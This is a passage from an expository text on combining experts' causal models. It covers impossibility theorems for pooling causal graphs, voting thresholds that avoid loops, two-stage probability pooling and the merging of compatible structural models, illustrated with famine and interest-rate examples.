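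Majority voting can produce a usable graph. In the first panel, Experts 1, 2 and 3 give three votes each to rainfall → yield and yield → famine, and two votes each to conflict → yield and conflict → famine, so the result is Expert 3's graph, which has no loop. But an agency that adopts majority voting before it hears from its experts can't be sure the result will be usable.

### The impossibility theorem

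Bradley and colleagues ask whether another rule could give that guarantee. They propose four conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The rule gives an answer for every combination of acyclic graphs that the experts might submit.
- *Acyclicity.* The pooled graph never contains a loop.
- *Unbiasedness.* The group's verdict on an arrow depends only on the experts' verdicts on that arrow (independence), and the rule treats yes and no alike (neutrality).
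- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no fixed expert whose graph always becomes the group's.

Their Theorem 1 is that, with three or more variables, no rule satisfies all four.

Independence for arrows corresponds to event-wise independence in probability pooling. It prevents an expert from swaying the vote on one arrow by misreporting an opinion about another. Neutrality means that the group's verdict on an arrow would reverse if the experts who drew it and those who left it out switched positions. If six votes to four are enough to adopt an arrow, six to four must also be enough to reject it. A neutral rule can use different procedures for different arrows. For example, the agency could let a climatologist decide what rainfall affects and put every other arrow to a majority vote. By the theorem, even rules this flexible can produce loops.

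The theorem follows from a more general result in Dietrich and List's *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* (2005). That result covers any collection of logically connected propositions that does not split into two unrelated parts and is complex enough in a precise sense, for which a three-arrow loop suffices. Their argument is fairly short when applied to causal arrows. A set of experts is *winning* on an arrow if the group adopts the arrow when exactly those experts draw it.

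1. When the experts split over an arrow, exactly one side is winning. This is what neutrality says.
2. A set that wins on V → W also wins on W → V. Let the set draw V → W and everyone else draw W → V. The group adopts V → W, so it must reject W → V. Everyone else has lost on W → V, so by step 1 the set wins on it.
3. The group adopts any arrow that everyone draws. Otherwise, by step 1, it would adopt some arrow V → W that nobody drew. By step 2 the same would hold for W → V, and a panel that drew no arrows at all would get a loop.
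4. A set that wins on V → W also wins on W → U. Let everyone draw U → V, let the set also draw V → W, and let everyone else also draw W → U. The group adopts the first two arrows and must reject the third, so the set wins on W → U. Repeating steps 2 and 4 shows that the winning sets are the same for every arrow.
5. If sets C and D both win, so does their overlap. Let C draw V → W, let D draw W → U, and let everyone outside the overlap draw U → V. Nobody has drawn all three arrows. The group adopts the first two and must reject U → V, so the experts outside the overlap lose and the overlap wins.
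6. Take the smallest winning set. By step 5, every other winning set contains it, and by step 3 it isn't empty. Suppose it had two or more members, and pick one of them. By step 1, either that person alone or everybody else would be a winning set. But neither of those contains the smallest one. So the smallest winning set has one member, who is a dictator.

Majority voting fails at step 5. J and K form a majority, and so do J and L, but J is the only person in both groups and would have to win alone against K and L.

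The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a similar theorem about rankings of candidates in 1951. Dietrich and List point out that their result, unlike Arrow's, still holds when the rankings need only be free of cycles and may leave some candidates unranked. Causal graphs need this stronger version because most pairs of variables in them have no arrow between them. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018), which applies two-stage pooling to machine learning, takes the theorem to mean that nobody can single out one correct rule for the first stage. A group has to give up one of the four conditions to get a graph.

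### Panels that disagree in an orderly way

Universal domain is the easiest condition to give up if the experts already agree on something. Suppose they agree on the order in time of the events that the variables describe, and that causes strictly precede their effects. Every arrow on every graph then points forward in that order, so the arrows can't form a loop, however few votes the agency requires. The first panel's graphs all fit such an order. Bradley and colleagues find this kind of agreement plausible in some situations. It is more likely for single events, such as a drought in spring and a failed harvest in autumn. It is less likely for conditions that last for years and overlap, such as conflict and famine, where J and L disagree about which comes first.

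List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, introduced a different restriction, called unidimensional alignment. It requires that the experts can be ordered on a line so that, for each arrow, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The order 1, 3, 2 works here because Experts 1 and 3 accept conflict → famine, Experts 3 and 2 accept conflict → yield, and all three accept the other two arrows. With an odd number of experts aligned this way, majority voting always returns the middle expert's graph, in this case Expert 3's. With an even number, it returns the arrows that the middle two share. Nobody is a dictator, because who is in the middle depends on everyone's views.

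J, K and L can't be put in such an order, because whichever expert is in the middle, the other two agree on an arrow that the middle expert rejects. Alignment is natural when a single attitude, such as how much harm one attributes to conflict, explains all the disagreements. It is harder to achieve in a large model, since 40 variables give 1,560 possible arrows and one ordering of the experts has to work for all of them. Discussion might align a panel, but the agency won't know whether the experts are aligned until it has seen their graphs.

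### Requiring more than a majority

A supermajority rule gives up neutrality by making it harder to adopt an arrow than to reject one. Bradley and colleagues show that with n experts and m variables, a rule that requires at least k votes for every arrow is certain to avoid loops if and only if

k > n × (m − 1)/m

| Variables | Votes needed from 10 experts | Votes needed from 100 experts |
|---|---|---|
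| 3 | 7 | 67 |
| 4 | 8 | 76 |
| 10 | 10 | 91 |
| 20 | 10 | 96 |

With 100 experts and four variables, keeping only the arrows that get at least 76 votes guarantees that the shared model has no loops. At most 24 experts can have left out any one of these arrows. A loop has at most four arrows, so if all of them were kept, at most 96 experts could have left out any part of the loop. At least four experts would then have drawn the whole loop, which is impossible because every expert's graph is acyclic. A threshold of 75 doesn't guarantee this. If the experts form four groups of 25, and each group leaves out only one arrow of the same four-arrow loop, a different one for each group, every arrow gets exactly 75 votes and the shared model contains the loop.

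These thresholds are so high that the pooled graph may have few arrows or none. A missing arrow is also a causal claim, because it denies that one variable directly influences another. With a threshold of 91 out of 100 experts, ten who leave an arrow out can overrule ninety who include it. For three experts and four variables, the formula requires unanimity, so the first panel would keep only rainfall → yield and yield → famine. Conflict would then have no arrows, and the pooled model would imply that a truce does nothing to prevent famine, although all three experts believe it would help.

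The threshold can differ between arrows. By the same counting argument, loops are impossible as long as the maximum numbers of opponents allowed for each arrow add up to less than n around every possible loop. Suppose the agency demands unanimity for any arrow into rainfall, since nobody expects famine or conflict to change the weather. It can then lower the threshold for all the other arrows from 76 to 67. A loop that avoids rainfall has at most three arrows, with at most 33 opponents each. A loop through rainfall has at most three such arrows, plus the arrow into rainfall, which has no opponents. Either way, the total is at most 99.

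In general, small panels can't avoid giving someone a veto. Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, study graphs in which arrows show which arguments attack which, but the mathematics also applies to causal arrows. Suppose a rule considers each arrow separately, uses the same method for all of them and always keeps the result acyclic. They prove that if there are at least as many variables as experts, at least one expert must be able to block any arrow. If nobody had a veto, then for each expert there would be a group without that expert whose support was enough to accept an arrow. No expert would belong to all of these groups. If each group drew a different arrow of a loop, the rule would accept the whole loop even though no expert had drawn all of it.

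A committee of eight voting on twelve variables this way must therefore give at least one member a veto, but a crowd of a thousand need not. A rule that treats the arrows differently can remove the veto. In an example from Chen and Endriss with two experts and two variables, A and B, the rule adopts A → B if either expert draws it, but B → A only if both do. This rule never produces a loop, and neither expert can block A → B.

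Vetoes are still better than a dictator, and a general theory of graph aggregation helps explain why causal graphs can settle for them. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, study how to combine graphs of any kind, including rankings, social networks and ways of sorting data into clusters. They consider rules that judge each edge separately, keep every edge that everyone accepts and add none that everyone rejects. What such a rule can do depends on which property of the graphs it must preserve:

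- Some properties are *contagious*, meaning that accepting one edge can force the group to accept a neighbouring edge, and that this can happen anywhere in the graph.
- Some are *implicative*, meaning that accepting two edges can force a third.
- Some are *disjunctive*, meaning that the group may have to accept at least one of two edges.

If the property is contagious and implicative, the only possible rules are oligarchies, which adopt an edge exactly when every member of some fixed group accepts it. If it is also disjunctive, only dictatorships are possible. Rankings have all three features, which gives Arrow's theorem. Acyclicity has none of them, because a ban on loops never requires an arrow to be drawn. A group that is unsure about an arrow can therefore omit it and keep the graph acyclic. Neutrality removes this option by requiring the rule to treat drawing and omitting arrows alike,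 which again leaves only dictatorships.

### Taking the arrows in order, or all together

The other half of unbiasedness is independence. A sequential priority rule gives it up by voting on the arrows in a fixed order and skipping any arrow that would complete a loop with those already adopted. The result is always acyclic. But J, K and L will get a different model depending on which arrow comes last:

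- If conflict → yield comes last, the group gets J's graph.
- If yield → famine comes last, the group gets K's graph.
- If famine → conflict comes last, the group gets L's graph.

A chair who knows the experts' opinions can therefore choose the outcome by choosing the order of the votes, as Bradley and colleagues warn. They suggest that the committee might vote in order of epistemic priority, for example by starting with the arrows that have the best evidence. This is sensible if the committee fixes the criterion before anyone has seen the graphs. Starting with the largest majorities would also stop the chair from choosing the order, but it doesn't work here because J, K and L give each of the three disputed arrows two votes.

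A distance-based rule evaluates the whole graph at once. The Hamming distance between two graphs is the number of ordered pairs of variables on which they disagree, and the rule picks an acyclic graph with the smallest total distance from the experts' graphs. For J, K and L, including a disputed arrow adds 1 to the total distance, since one expert rejects it, and leaving it out adds 2. The loop has a total of only 3 but isn't allowed. Dropping any one of its arrows gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The three best graphs are therefore J's, K's and L's own, and the rule needs a tie-breaker.

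Distance-based rules can also be hard to compute. There are 543 acyclic graphs on four labelled variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten. A good search algorithm doesn't have to examine them all, but Endriss and Grandi note that distance-based rules are typically intractable, whereas threshold rules require only counting. The agency can therefore use a distance-based rule for a small panel model, but may have to accept an approximate answer for a large one.

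Another weakness of Hamming distance as a measure of causal disagreement is that it gives every arrow the same weight, whether or not the arrow affects the agency's decision. The agency could draw opposite conclusions about a truce from two graphs that differ by one arrow, and the same conclusion from two that differ by six.

### Loops that may be real

Bradley and colleagues also consider giving up acyclicity but reject it because most theorists of causation hold that causal relations contain no loops. Yet the loop that J, K and L produced is plausible for a region over several years. A poor harvest leads to famine, hungry people take up arms, and the fighting ruins the next harvest.

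Nothing in this story requires a cyclic graph. The next harvest is a different event from the first, so it can have its own variable:

Yield in year 1 → famine in year 1 → conflict in year 1 → yield in year 2

With dated variables, J, K and L might all be right, each having described two links of the same chain. Such a model satisfies the temporal-order condition, so the agency could safely use any threshold. However, the model would be larger, and the agency would have to ask a second round of questions. K drew no arrow from yield to famine. K may have just left out the earlier part of the chain, in which case the dated chain is fine, or K may believe that this region's famines have nothing to do with its harvests. The agency can't tell which from the original votes.

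Sometimes feedback is too fast for dates to be practical, as when prices and demand adjust to each other within hours. Structural equations can contain a loop, but they may then have several solutions or none. Suppose that conflict breaks out exactly when the harvest is poor, and that the harvest is poor exactly when there is conflict. Peace with a good harvest satisfies both equations, and so does conflict with a poor one. If the second equation instead makes the harvest poor exactly when there is no conflict, there is no solution. A group whose members believe in fast feedback may have good reason to use a cyclic model despite these complications. But when every member has drawn an acyclic graph, a loop in the result may come only from the way the votes were counted, and accepting it would commit the group to feedback that no member proposed.

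### Agreement on the effect but not on the route

Voting can also leave too few arrows. Bradley and colleagues describe a case in which everyone believes that one variable affects another, but each person thinks it does so through a different intermediate variable. Suppose five experts agree that conflict causes famine. One thinks it does so by closing roads, and the others name burnt crops, stolen livestock, fleeing farm workers and shut markets. Each route has two arrows, one from conflict to the intermediate variable and one from there to famine. That makes ten arrows, each with one vote out of five. A majority vote rejects all ten, so the pooled graph implies that conflict has no effect on famine, even though all five experts believe it does.

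List and Pettit have a similar example about a workplace. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. A majority accepts each of three points: the danger is serious, the device would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. A vote on the reasons would overturn their unanimous conclusion, as a vote on the arrows does for the five experts.

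Bradley and colleagues use their case to argue that a group may need to depart substantially from independence, but they don't propose a rule for doing so. The rules above that relax independence don't help. A sequential rule with majority voting still rejects every arrow. The Hamming rule also returns an empty graph, because adopting any one of the ten arrows adds 4 to the total distance, while leaving it out adds only 1. Both rules depart from majority voting only to prevent a loop, and there is no loop here.

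Lowering the threshold to one vote would keep all five routes, but it would also allow many loops in other cases. Endriss and Grandi discuss a rule that compares arrows from the same source and keeps those with the most votes. Every arrow from conflict has one vote, so all five survive, as do the five arrows into famine. (The rule needs an exception for variables from which nobody has drawn an arrow, because it would otherwise keep every possible arrow from them.) But the rule doesn't prevent loops, and it would produce one for J, K and L.

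The experts can instead be asked whether conflict affects famine at all, directly or indirectly, and all five say yes. Answers to such questions must be transitive, meaning that if V affects W and W affects U, then V affects U. Transitivity is both contagious and implicative, so Endriss and Grandi's theorem applies. With three or more variables, any rule that judges each claim separately, accepts any claim everyone accepts, rejects any claim everyone rejects, and preserves transitivity must be an oligarchy. Banning loops as well doesn't avoid this result, because the graphs needed in their proof for transitivity have no loops.

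An oligarchy of all five experts would at least keep the claim that conflict affects famine. That claim is enough for an agency to decide whether to support a truce, but not whether to guard the fields or reopen the roads. A single dissenter can also remove any claim of indirect influence. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that their merging method keeps indirect influences and creates no loops, but their proof covers only models that are already compatible.

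A group can also adopt the graph of the expert who best represents it. Endriss and Grandi call this a representative-voter rule. One version picks the expert whose graph is closest to the majority's. The rule is quick to compute and keeps every property that all the experts' graphs share, including the absence of loops and any indirect influence that everyone accepts. For the first panel, it picks Expert 3. For the five experts, any choice keeps the effect of conflict on famine, but through only one of the five routes (roads, crops, livestock, workers or markets), so the rule ignores what the other four experts know. No one is a dictator, since a different set of graphs may produce a different winner. The rule also leaves a tie among J, K and L.

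Bradley and colleagues' last option is to name a trusted expert in advance and adopt that person's graph. This violates non-dictatorship, and they don't find it attractive in general, because the point of consulting several experts is to use what each one knows. But they accept it as an occasional compromise if the dictatorship covers only the arrows. The agency would take its graph from one person but use the whole panel's judgments for the probabilities, such as how likely a drought is or how much a failed harvest raises the risk of famine.

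## Setting the probabilities once the arrows are agreed

Once the agency has an agreed graph, it still has to fill in the probability table for each variable. For this second stage of aggregation, Bradley and colleagues propose pooling the experts' tables row by row. For each variable and each combination of its parents' values, the agency merges the experts' conditional probabilities, for instance by linear or logarithmic pooling. It then multiplies the pooled tables together.

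Their illustration uses a new famine graph, in which rainfall affects crop yield, yield affects conflict, and yield and conflict both affect famine:

Pr(R, Y, P, F) = Pr(R) × Pr(Y | R) × Pr(P | Y) × Pr(F | Y, P)

If each variable has two values, an expert gives one number for rainfall, two for yield, two for conflict and four for famine, nine in total. The full joint distribution has 16 states and needs 15 numbers. The nine numbers are also easier to estimate. An agronomist can estimate the chance of a good harvest after poor rain, but hardly anyone has a view on the chance of high rainfall, a poor harvest, peace and famine all together. The graph must be sparse for this to reduce the count, since a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables also needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 numbers. With 20 variables and at most three parents each, an expert gives at most 160 numbers instead of more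 than a million.

### What survives and who gets a say

The agreed arrows in the graph above imply that rainfall and conflict are independent given the yield, so in the pooled model, rainfall adds nothing to a forecast of conflict once the yield is known.

Pooling table by table also avoids a failure of logarithmic pooling, which gave drought and conflict a 17 per cent chance of coinciding when both experts had said 25 per cent. It keeps the 25 per cent and changes only the entry the experts disagree on, the risk of famine when drought and conflict coincide. Their estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.5 under either kind of average. The impossibility theorems for pooling don't apply, because the pooled probability of a state no longer depends only on the experts' probabilities for that state.

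Bradley and colleagues don't guarantee that a shared independence will survive if it doesn't follow from the agreed graph. It may disappear, for example, if some experts accept it only because their numbers happen to cancel. If all the experts draw the same graph and none of them has such accidental independencies, every shared independence survives.

The promise also holds only if the rule for choosing the arrows is "reasonable", and majority voting can fail that condition. Suppose three experts vote on the chain conflict → closed roads → high food prices → theft, and each rejects a different arrow. In all three models, conflict and theft are independent. But every arrow passes by two votes to one, so theft depends on conflict in the pooled model. The majority may be right about the chain, but the group has lost a causal independence that everyone accepted. A threshold high enough to rule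 out loops would have prevented this, because for any path in the pooled graph, at least one expert must then have drawn all of its arrows.

The agency can now weight people by their expertise on each variable, which linear pooling of whole distributions rules out. Each row of each table is a separate distribution, so the agency can rely mostly on a climatologist for rainfall, an agronomist for yield and a political scientist for conflict. Within a row, each person's weight must still be the same for all values, such as drought and flood. The agency could go further and take each table from a single specialist. Bradley and colleagues prefer to balance competence against diversity, because research on group judgment finds advantages in consulting more people if all of them are competent enough.

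### When the arrow is reversed

Pennock and Wellman had raised an objection to pooling within tables, which they call family aggregation, 15 years before Bradley and colleagues published their method. Their paper opens with the effect of interest rates on inflation, and their numerical example can be read as a disagreement between two economists about it:

| | Economist 1 | Economist 2 | Average |
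|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates rise (A₁) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Inflation rises (A₂) if rates rise | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Inflation rises if rates don't | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

With the arrow from interest rates to inflation, the pooled probability that both rise is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.300. Suppose both economists reverse the arrow without changing their probability for any state. Their probabilities that inflation rises are 0.56 and 0.70, and their probabilities that rates rise given that inflation does are 0.143 and 0.914. These average 0.63 and 0.529, so the pooled probability that both rise becomes 0.333. Geometric averages also depend on the arrow's direction, giving 0.310 with the original arrow and 0.362 with the reversed one.

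Pennock and Wellman's Proposition 2 generalises the example. If the pooled distribution may depend only on the experts' joint distributions, no rule can pool each table separately, match the experts when they agree on everything, and avoid a dictator. The proof uses the fact that a joint distribution can be written with the events in any order. If an event comes first, its table contains its plain probability, so the rule must pool plain probabilities. If it comes last, its table contains its probability given all the other events, so the same rule must pool those too, and the two results must be consistent with each other. Norman Dalkey had proved in 1975 that only a dictatorship can pool both consistently while respecting unanimity.

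There is a good defense of the two-stage method, which is that its input includes the arrows. It would be absurd for the answer to depend on their direction if they were only a way of writing down a distribution, but if they are causal claims, reversing one means the economists have changed their minds about something important. In the first graph, a central bank that raises interest rates affects inflation. In the second it doesn't, and the probability of inflation stays at 0.56 for one economist and 0.70 for the other. The two graphs express different opinions that happen to imply the same probabilities, and a rule for pooling causal models can treat them differently.

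Pearl's view of causal networks also gives a positive reason to pool along causal arrows. He holds that each table in a network represents a stable mechanism, which could change while the others stayed the same (quoted in Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026, *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*). If Economist 1 revises the forecast for interest rates, the group's estimate of what a rise would do to inflation should therefore not change, and in the two-stage model it stays at 0.6.

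The reply is less convincing for someone who only wants a forecast. If one member of a panel split over the direction of the arrow changed their mind, the group's probability could move from 0.300 to 0.333 even though nobody's own forecast had changed. Both figures are below 0.36, the average of the economists' own probabilities that both will rise (0.08 and 0.64). Someone betting on that outcome might reasonably prefer 0.36.

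### Pooling first or intervening first

However, the linear pool that gives 0.36 is a poor guide to action. Suppose the central bank asks how likely inflation is to rise if the bank raises interest rates, an intervention written do(A₁). The economists answer 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.60. If the bank instead averages their joint distributions, it gets 0.36 for a rise in both rates and inflation and 0.5 for a rise in rates, so the probability that inflation rises given a rise in rates is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72.

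The figures differ because a linear pool treats a rise in rates as evidence about which economist is right, just as it treated a drought in the famine example. Economist 2 thought a rise four times as likely as Economist 1 did, so seeing one raises Economist 2's weight from 0.5 to 0.8. The pooled figure is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. But if the bank raises rates to test the effect, the rise is not evidence for either economist. Their weights should stay equal, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60.

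In causal terms, which economist is right acts as a hidden common cause of interest rates and inflation. Saeed, Panigrahi and Uhler (2020), in *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs*, apply this idea to data that come from several causal models, such as gene measurements from patients with different subtypes of a disease. They add a variable for the model that produced each observation, with an arrow to every variable whose table differs between the models. In the economists' case, this added variable points to both interest rates and inflation.

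*Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (Varici, Katz and colleagues, 2024) defines an intervention on such a mixture in the same way, by intervening in each model separately and then averaging the results with the original weights. This calculation gives 0.60. The paper also shows how hard it is to recover the arrows from a mixture alone. Two variables that no model connects can remain dependent whatever else is held fixed, and experimenters may have to intervene on several variables at once to find the real arrows. The bank can avoid this problem by keeping the economists' models separate until it has calculated the intervention's effect in each.

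Getting the order wrong can even reverse the advice. Suppose both economists think raising rates would lower the probability of inflation by 10 percentage points, from 0.3 to 0.2 for Economist 1 and from 0.8 to 0.7 for Economist 2. They still think rates will rise with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, respectively. In the linear pool, inflation has a probability of 0.60 if rates rise and 0.40 if they don't. A bank that read this difference as a causal effect would conclude that raising rates makes inflation more likely, which neither economist believes.

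Leitgeb's *Imaging all the People* explains when the order of updating and pooling makes no difference. Imaging updates on a change in the world by moving the probability of each state to the state or states that the change would produce from it. Peter Gärdenfors proved in 1982 that applying an update rule before or after linear pooling always gives the same result if and only if the rule is imaging with one fixed scheme for moving the probabilities.

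In Leitgeb's example, a fruit basket contains an apple and a banana, only a pear, or only an apple. One person gives these possibilities probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and another gives each 1/3. If they learn that there was never a banana, the group's probability of an apple is 7/20 if they update first and 1/3 if they pool first. If they learn instead that someone has taken any banana that was there, the probability is 1/2 in either order. They disagree about what was in the basket, but both know that taking a banana leaves the apple where it was. The economists disagree about the effect of the action, so they have no common scheme for moving probabilities, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will get the same result in either order.

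The two-stage method doesn't remove the problem entirely either. It gives 0.60 for the bank because interest rates act on inflation directly, but its result can differ from the average prediction when an effect runs through several tables. Suppose Expert A thinks that conflict ruins the harvest with probability 0.9 and that a ruined harvest causes famine with probability 0.9. Expert B puts both at 0.1, and both experts think that famine occurs only after a ruined harvest. If conflict breaks out, they predict famine with probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01, an average of 0.41. Averaging the tables first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

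The lower figure comes from giving equal weight to four models: A's, B's, and two hybrids that each take one link from A and the other from B. That makes sense if an expert who is right about the harvest is not much more likely to be right about famine. But if A's pessimism about both links comes from a single belief, such as that the region's farmers have no reserves, A is probably right about both or wrong about both, and 0.41 is the better estimate. The agency can't tell from the tables which case applies, so it would have to ask the experts for their reasons.

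A group could avoid the choice of order by reporting a set of probabilities. Stewart and Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, find that pooling into such sets gives the same result whether it happens before or after updating, for both ordinary updating and imaging, and that no method that returns a single distribution is as versatile. With the two economists in the table, the group would tell the bank that a rise in rates leads to higher inflation with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The range is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the rise would help, since one economist thinks it would and the other thinks the opposite.

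### What to ask someone who rejects the graph

The second stage requires probabilities from every expert, including those who lost the vote on the arrows. In Bradley and colleagues' graph, crop yield affects conflict. A dissenter might think that conflict affects crop yield instead. She might give conflict a probability of 0.2, and a poor harvest a probability of 0.8 if there is conflict and 0.3 if there isn't. The agency asks her how likely conflict is after a poor harvest and after a good one. Bradley and colleagues distinguish three ways to understand this question.

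On the evidential reading, she says what she would believe after learning how the harvest turned out. She would take a poor harvest as evidence of fighting, so her answer is 0.16/0.40 = 0.40, compared with about 0.07 after a good harvest.

On the causal reading, she supposes that an intervention sets the harvest and works out the result in her own graph. She thinks harvests don't affect conflict, so she answers 0.2 in both cases.

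On the hypothetical reading, she assumes the agreed graph is correct and says what the probabilities would then be, but she can't derive them from her own model.

Gebharter and colleagues illustrate the difference between the evidential and causal readings with a model in which fire sets off an alarm. On the evidential reading, learning that the alarm has gone off raises the probability of a fire from 0.5 to 3.2 per cent. On the causal reading, something outside the model sets off the alarm, so the probability of a fire stays at 0.5 per cent. The probability that people evacuate is 98 per cent on both readings, because evacuation is an effect of the alarm. The readings can therefore differ only when the expert doesn't accept the group's arrows into the variable.

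The evidential reading is dangerous for an agency planning interventions, because the dissenter's 0.40 and 0.07 would enter the pooled table as strong support for the view that better harvests prevent war, which she rejects. On the causal reading, her two equal numbers pull the estimated effect towards zero, so she still influences the arrow's strength even though she lost the vote on whether it exists. That seems fair, and it fits the earlier advice to intervene before pooling. However, the pooled model may then make poor forecasts for someone who only observes harvests, because it leaves out the correlation the dissenter expects.

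On the causal reading, the agency also needs to tell its experts whether to include indirect effects, or their probabilities won't be comparable. Another dissenter might think that poor yields cause famine and famine causes conflict, so an intervention on yield changes the chance of conflict, but only through famine. Bradley and colleagues' calculation includes such indirect effects. They also describe a version restricted to direct effects, in which this dissenter would give the same probability of conflict whatever the harvest.

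The hypothetical reading seems the most natural, since the group has already adopted the graph and wants probabilities for it. But Bradley and colleagues find it unclear whether, or how, one could derive these probabilities from an expert's Bayesian network, and leave the question to future research. The dissenter's network includes no effect of yield on conflict, so it gives no information about how strong that effect would be.

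She could answer if she had more than one model in mind. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, describe a person who is uncertain which causal model is true and gives each possible model a probability. If the dissenter gave a total probability of one tenth to the models that fit the agreed graph, she could set the others aside and average the answers from those that fit. But the agency would have to ask her for much more than one graph and its tables, and the method fails if she gives the agreed graph zero probability. It is also unclear how much else she should reconsider. If she treats the agreed graph as new information, she has learned that her colleagues were right and she was wrong, and she may want to defer to them on rainfall too.

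### The price of a high bar for arrows

The fewer arrows a group accepts, the more independencies the pooled model must contain. In the extreme case of a graph without arrows, every variable is independent of every other. Bradley and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the experts believe in few causal links, but it is a problem if the graph is sparse only because the voting rule set a high threshold.

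Suppose an agency with 100 experts and ten variables rules out loops by requiring 91 votes for each arrow. Ninety experts draw an arrow from conflict to famine. They put the risk of famine at 0.5 in wartime and 0.1 in peacetime, and the chance of war at 0.25, so their overall probability of famine is 0.2. The other ten think conflict makes no difference and also put the probability of famine at 0.2. The arrow fails by one vote. If famine has no other parents, its probability table has a single entry, 0.2, which the pooled model uses in both war and peace.

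If the agency had accepted the arrow and used the causal reading, the pooled risk would have been 0.47 in wartime and 0.11 in peacetime, with the ten doubters slightly reducing the gap. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a more serious error than adding an unnecessary one, because no choice of numbers can restore the missing effect. When the graph has an extra arrow, the experts can still make its effect nearly vanish by giving similar numbers for every value of the supposed cause.

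This favours a low threshold where the variables have an agreed order in time, since that order already rules out loops. But each additional two-valued parent doubles the size of the child variable's probability table, and experts soon have to estimate probabilities for combinations of causes that none of them has seen.

Fusing Bayesian networks involves the same conflict. A fused graph that represents only independencies found in every input can become too dense to use. *Bayesian Network Structural Consensus via Greedy Min-Cut Analysis* (2025) therefore scores the arrows and leaves out those with little support among the input networks. *Structural Fusion of Bayesian Networks with Limited Treewidth Using Genetic Algorithms* (2026) likewise relaxes the idea of consensus to get usable models. Like the earlier fusion algorithm, both methods can reverse arrows, so they help more with a model's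 size than with its causal content.

Bradley and colleagues don't resolve this trade-off. They end their paper by asking for a rule that avoids loops and is neither too permissive nor too restrictive about arrows.

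## Merging models from people who know different parts

The famine experts all modelled the same four variables, so wherever their graphs differed, at least one expert had to be wrong. But when two experts include different variables, their graphs can differ without either being wrong. For example, a meteorologist might draw an arrow from drought straight to famine, while an agronomist puts failed harvests in between. Alrajeh and colleagues, who published their method in 2018 and expanded it in 2020, merge models only when they don't have to overrule any expert. For each variable, the merged model uses the equation from the expert who described its causes in more detail.

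In these models, a variable is exogenous if its value comes from outside the model and endogenous if the model has an equation for it. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable, and the equations then determine the values of the endogenous ones.

### When one model dominates another

Model M₁ dominates model M₂ with respect to a variable C if the two models agree on how C depends on the variables they share, though M₁ may have more detail about what happens in between. Alrajeh and colleagues state this as three conditions:

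- *MI1.* The parents of C in M₂ are exactly the nearest ancestors of C in M₁ that also appear in M₂. (An ancestor of C is a variable with a path of arrows to C. It counts as nearest if some such path contains no other variable from M₂ on the way.)
- *MI2.* In M₁, every path from an exogenous variable to C goes through one of C's parents in M₂.
- *MI3.* Let X be all the shared variables except C. For every setting x, every value c and every pair of contexts, C = c in M₁ under do(X = x) if and only if C = c in M₂ under do(X = x).

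Suppose the meteorologist thinks that famine occurs exactly when there is a drought. The agronomist thinks that harvests fail exactly when there is a drought, and that famine occurs exactly when harvests fail. The agronomist's model dominates with respect to famine. It would violate MI2 if it also included locusts as an outside cause of failed harvests, because famine could then strike in a wet year, which the meteorologist's equation rules out. It would violate MI3 if rainfall had three levels and the meteorologist expected famine after low rainfall, but the agronomist expected it only after no rainfall. The dominating model is more detailed, but it isn't necessarily right.

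Two models are fully compatible if they give each shared variable the same possible values and if, for each shared variable that at least one of them explains, one model dominates the other. The dominant model can differ between variables. The merged model contains every variable from either model. A shared variable gets its equation from the dominant model, and any other variable keeps its only equation.

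### What the merge guarantees

Theorem 4.8 in the 2020 paper lists what follows for fully compatible models:

- If each model dominates the other with respect to a variable, they give it the same parents and the same equation, so it doesn't matter which one supplies it.
- The merged model has no loops.
- One variable is an ancestor of another in an expert's model if and only if it is also an ancestor in the merged model.
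- Any claim about an expert's endogenous variables, including claims about interventions, is true in that expert's model if and only if it is true in the merged model.
- The order of merging makes no difference, provided that the models stay compatible at each step.

Pairwise compatibility isn't enough to merge models from three or more experts. Every smaller group of models must also be compatible, and each model must be compatible with the merger of all the others.

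These guarantees are much stronger than those of voting or averaging, because the merged model keeps all of each expert's conclusions. It can also answer questions that no expert could answer alone, such as what would happen if an agency changed both a variable that only the first expert included and one that only the second included.

Requiring partial models to fit together can rule out models that each contributor's data alone would allow. Suppose one researcher has data only on drought and famine, and another only on conflict and famine. Many structural equations may fit each data set. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) shows that some pairs of models cannot both be part of a single larger model, even though each fits its own data.

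### From famine to prisons

Experts 1 and 2 have incompatible models of famine. Expert 1 gives famine two parents, crop yield and conflict, while Expert 2 gives it only crop yield. Both models contain all four variables, so the difference can't come from one being more detailed than the other. In general, if two models have the same variables, a variable's nearest ancestors are its parents. MI1 then requires the same arrows and MI3 the same equations, so the models are compatible only if they are identical.

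The method does better on an example from criminology. In 2013, Sampson, Winship and Knight combined two accounts of domestic violence by hand. In the first, arrest policy affects violence, violence affects whether victims call the police, and calls affect arrests. In the second, violence affects arrests directly, and arrests affect repeat violence through formal and informal sanctions. The two accounts share only violence and arrests, and the first has more detail on both. The method therefore produces a model that runs from arrest policy through violence, calls, arrests and sanctions to repeat violence, the same graph that Sampson and colleagues drew.

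Because Sampson and colleagues gave no equations, Alrajeh and colleagues have to assume that the two accounts would give the same numbers. They also have to assume that whatever drives arrest policy in the first model is among the outside causes of violence in the second. Otherwise a new policy could change the amount of violence while everything else in the second expert's model stayed the same, and that model couldn't explain the change.

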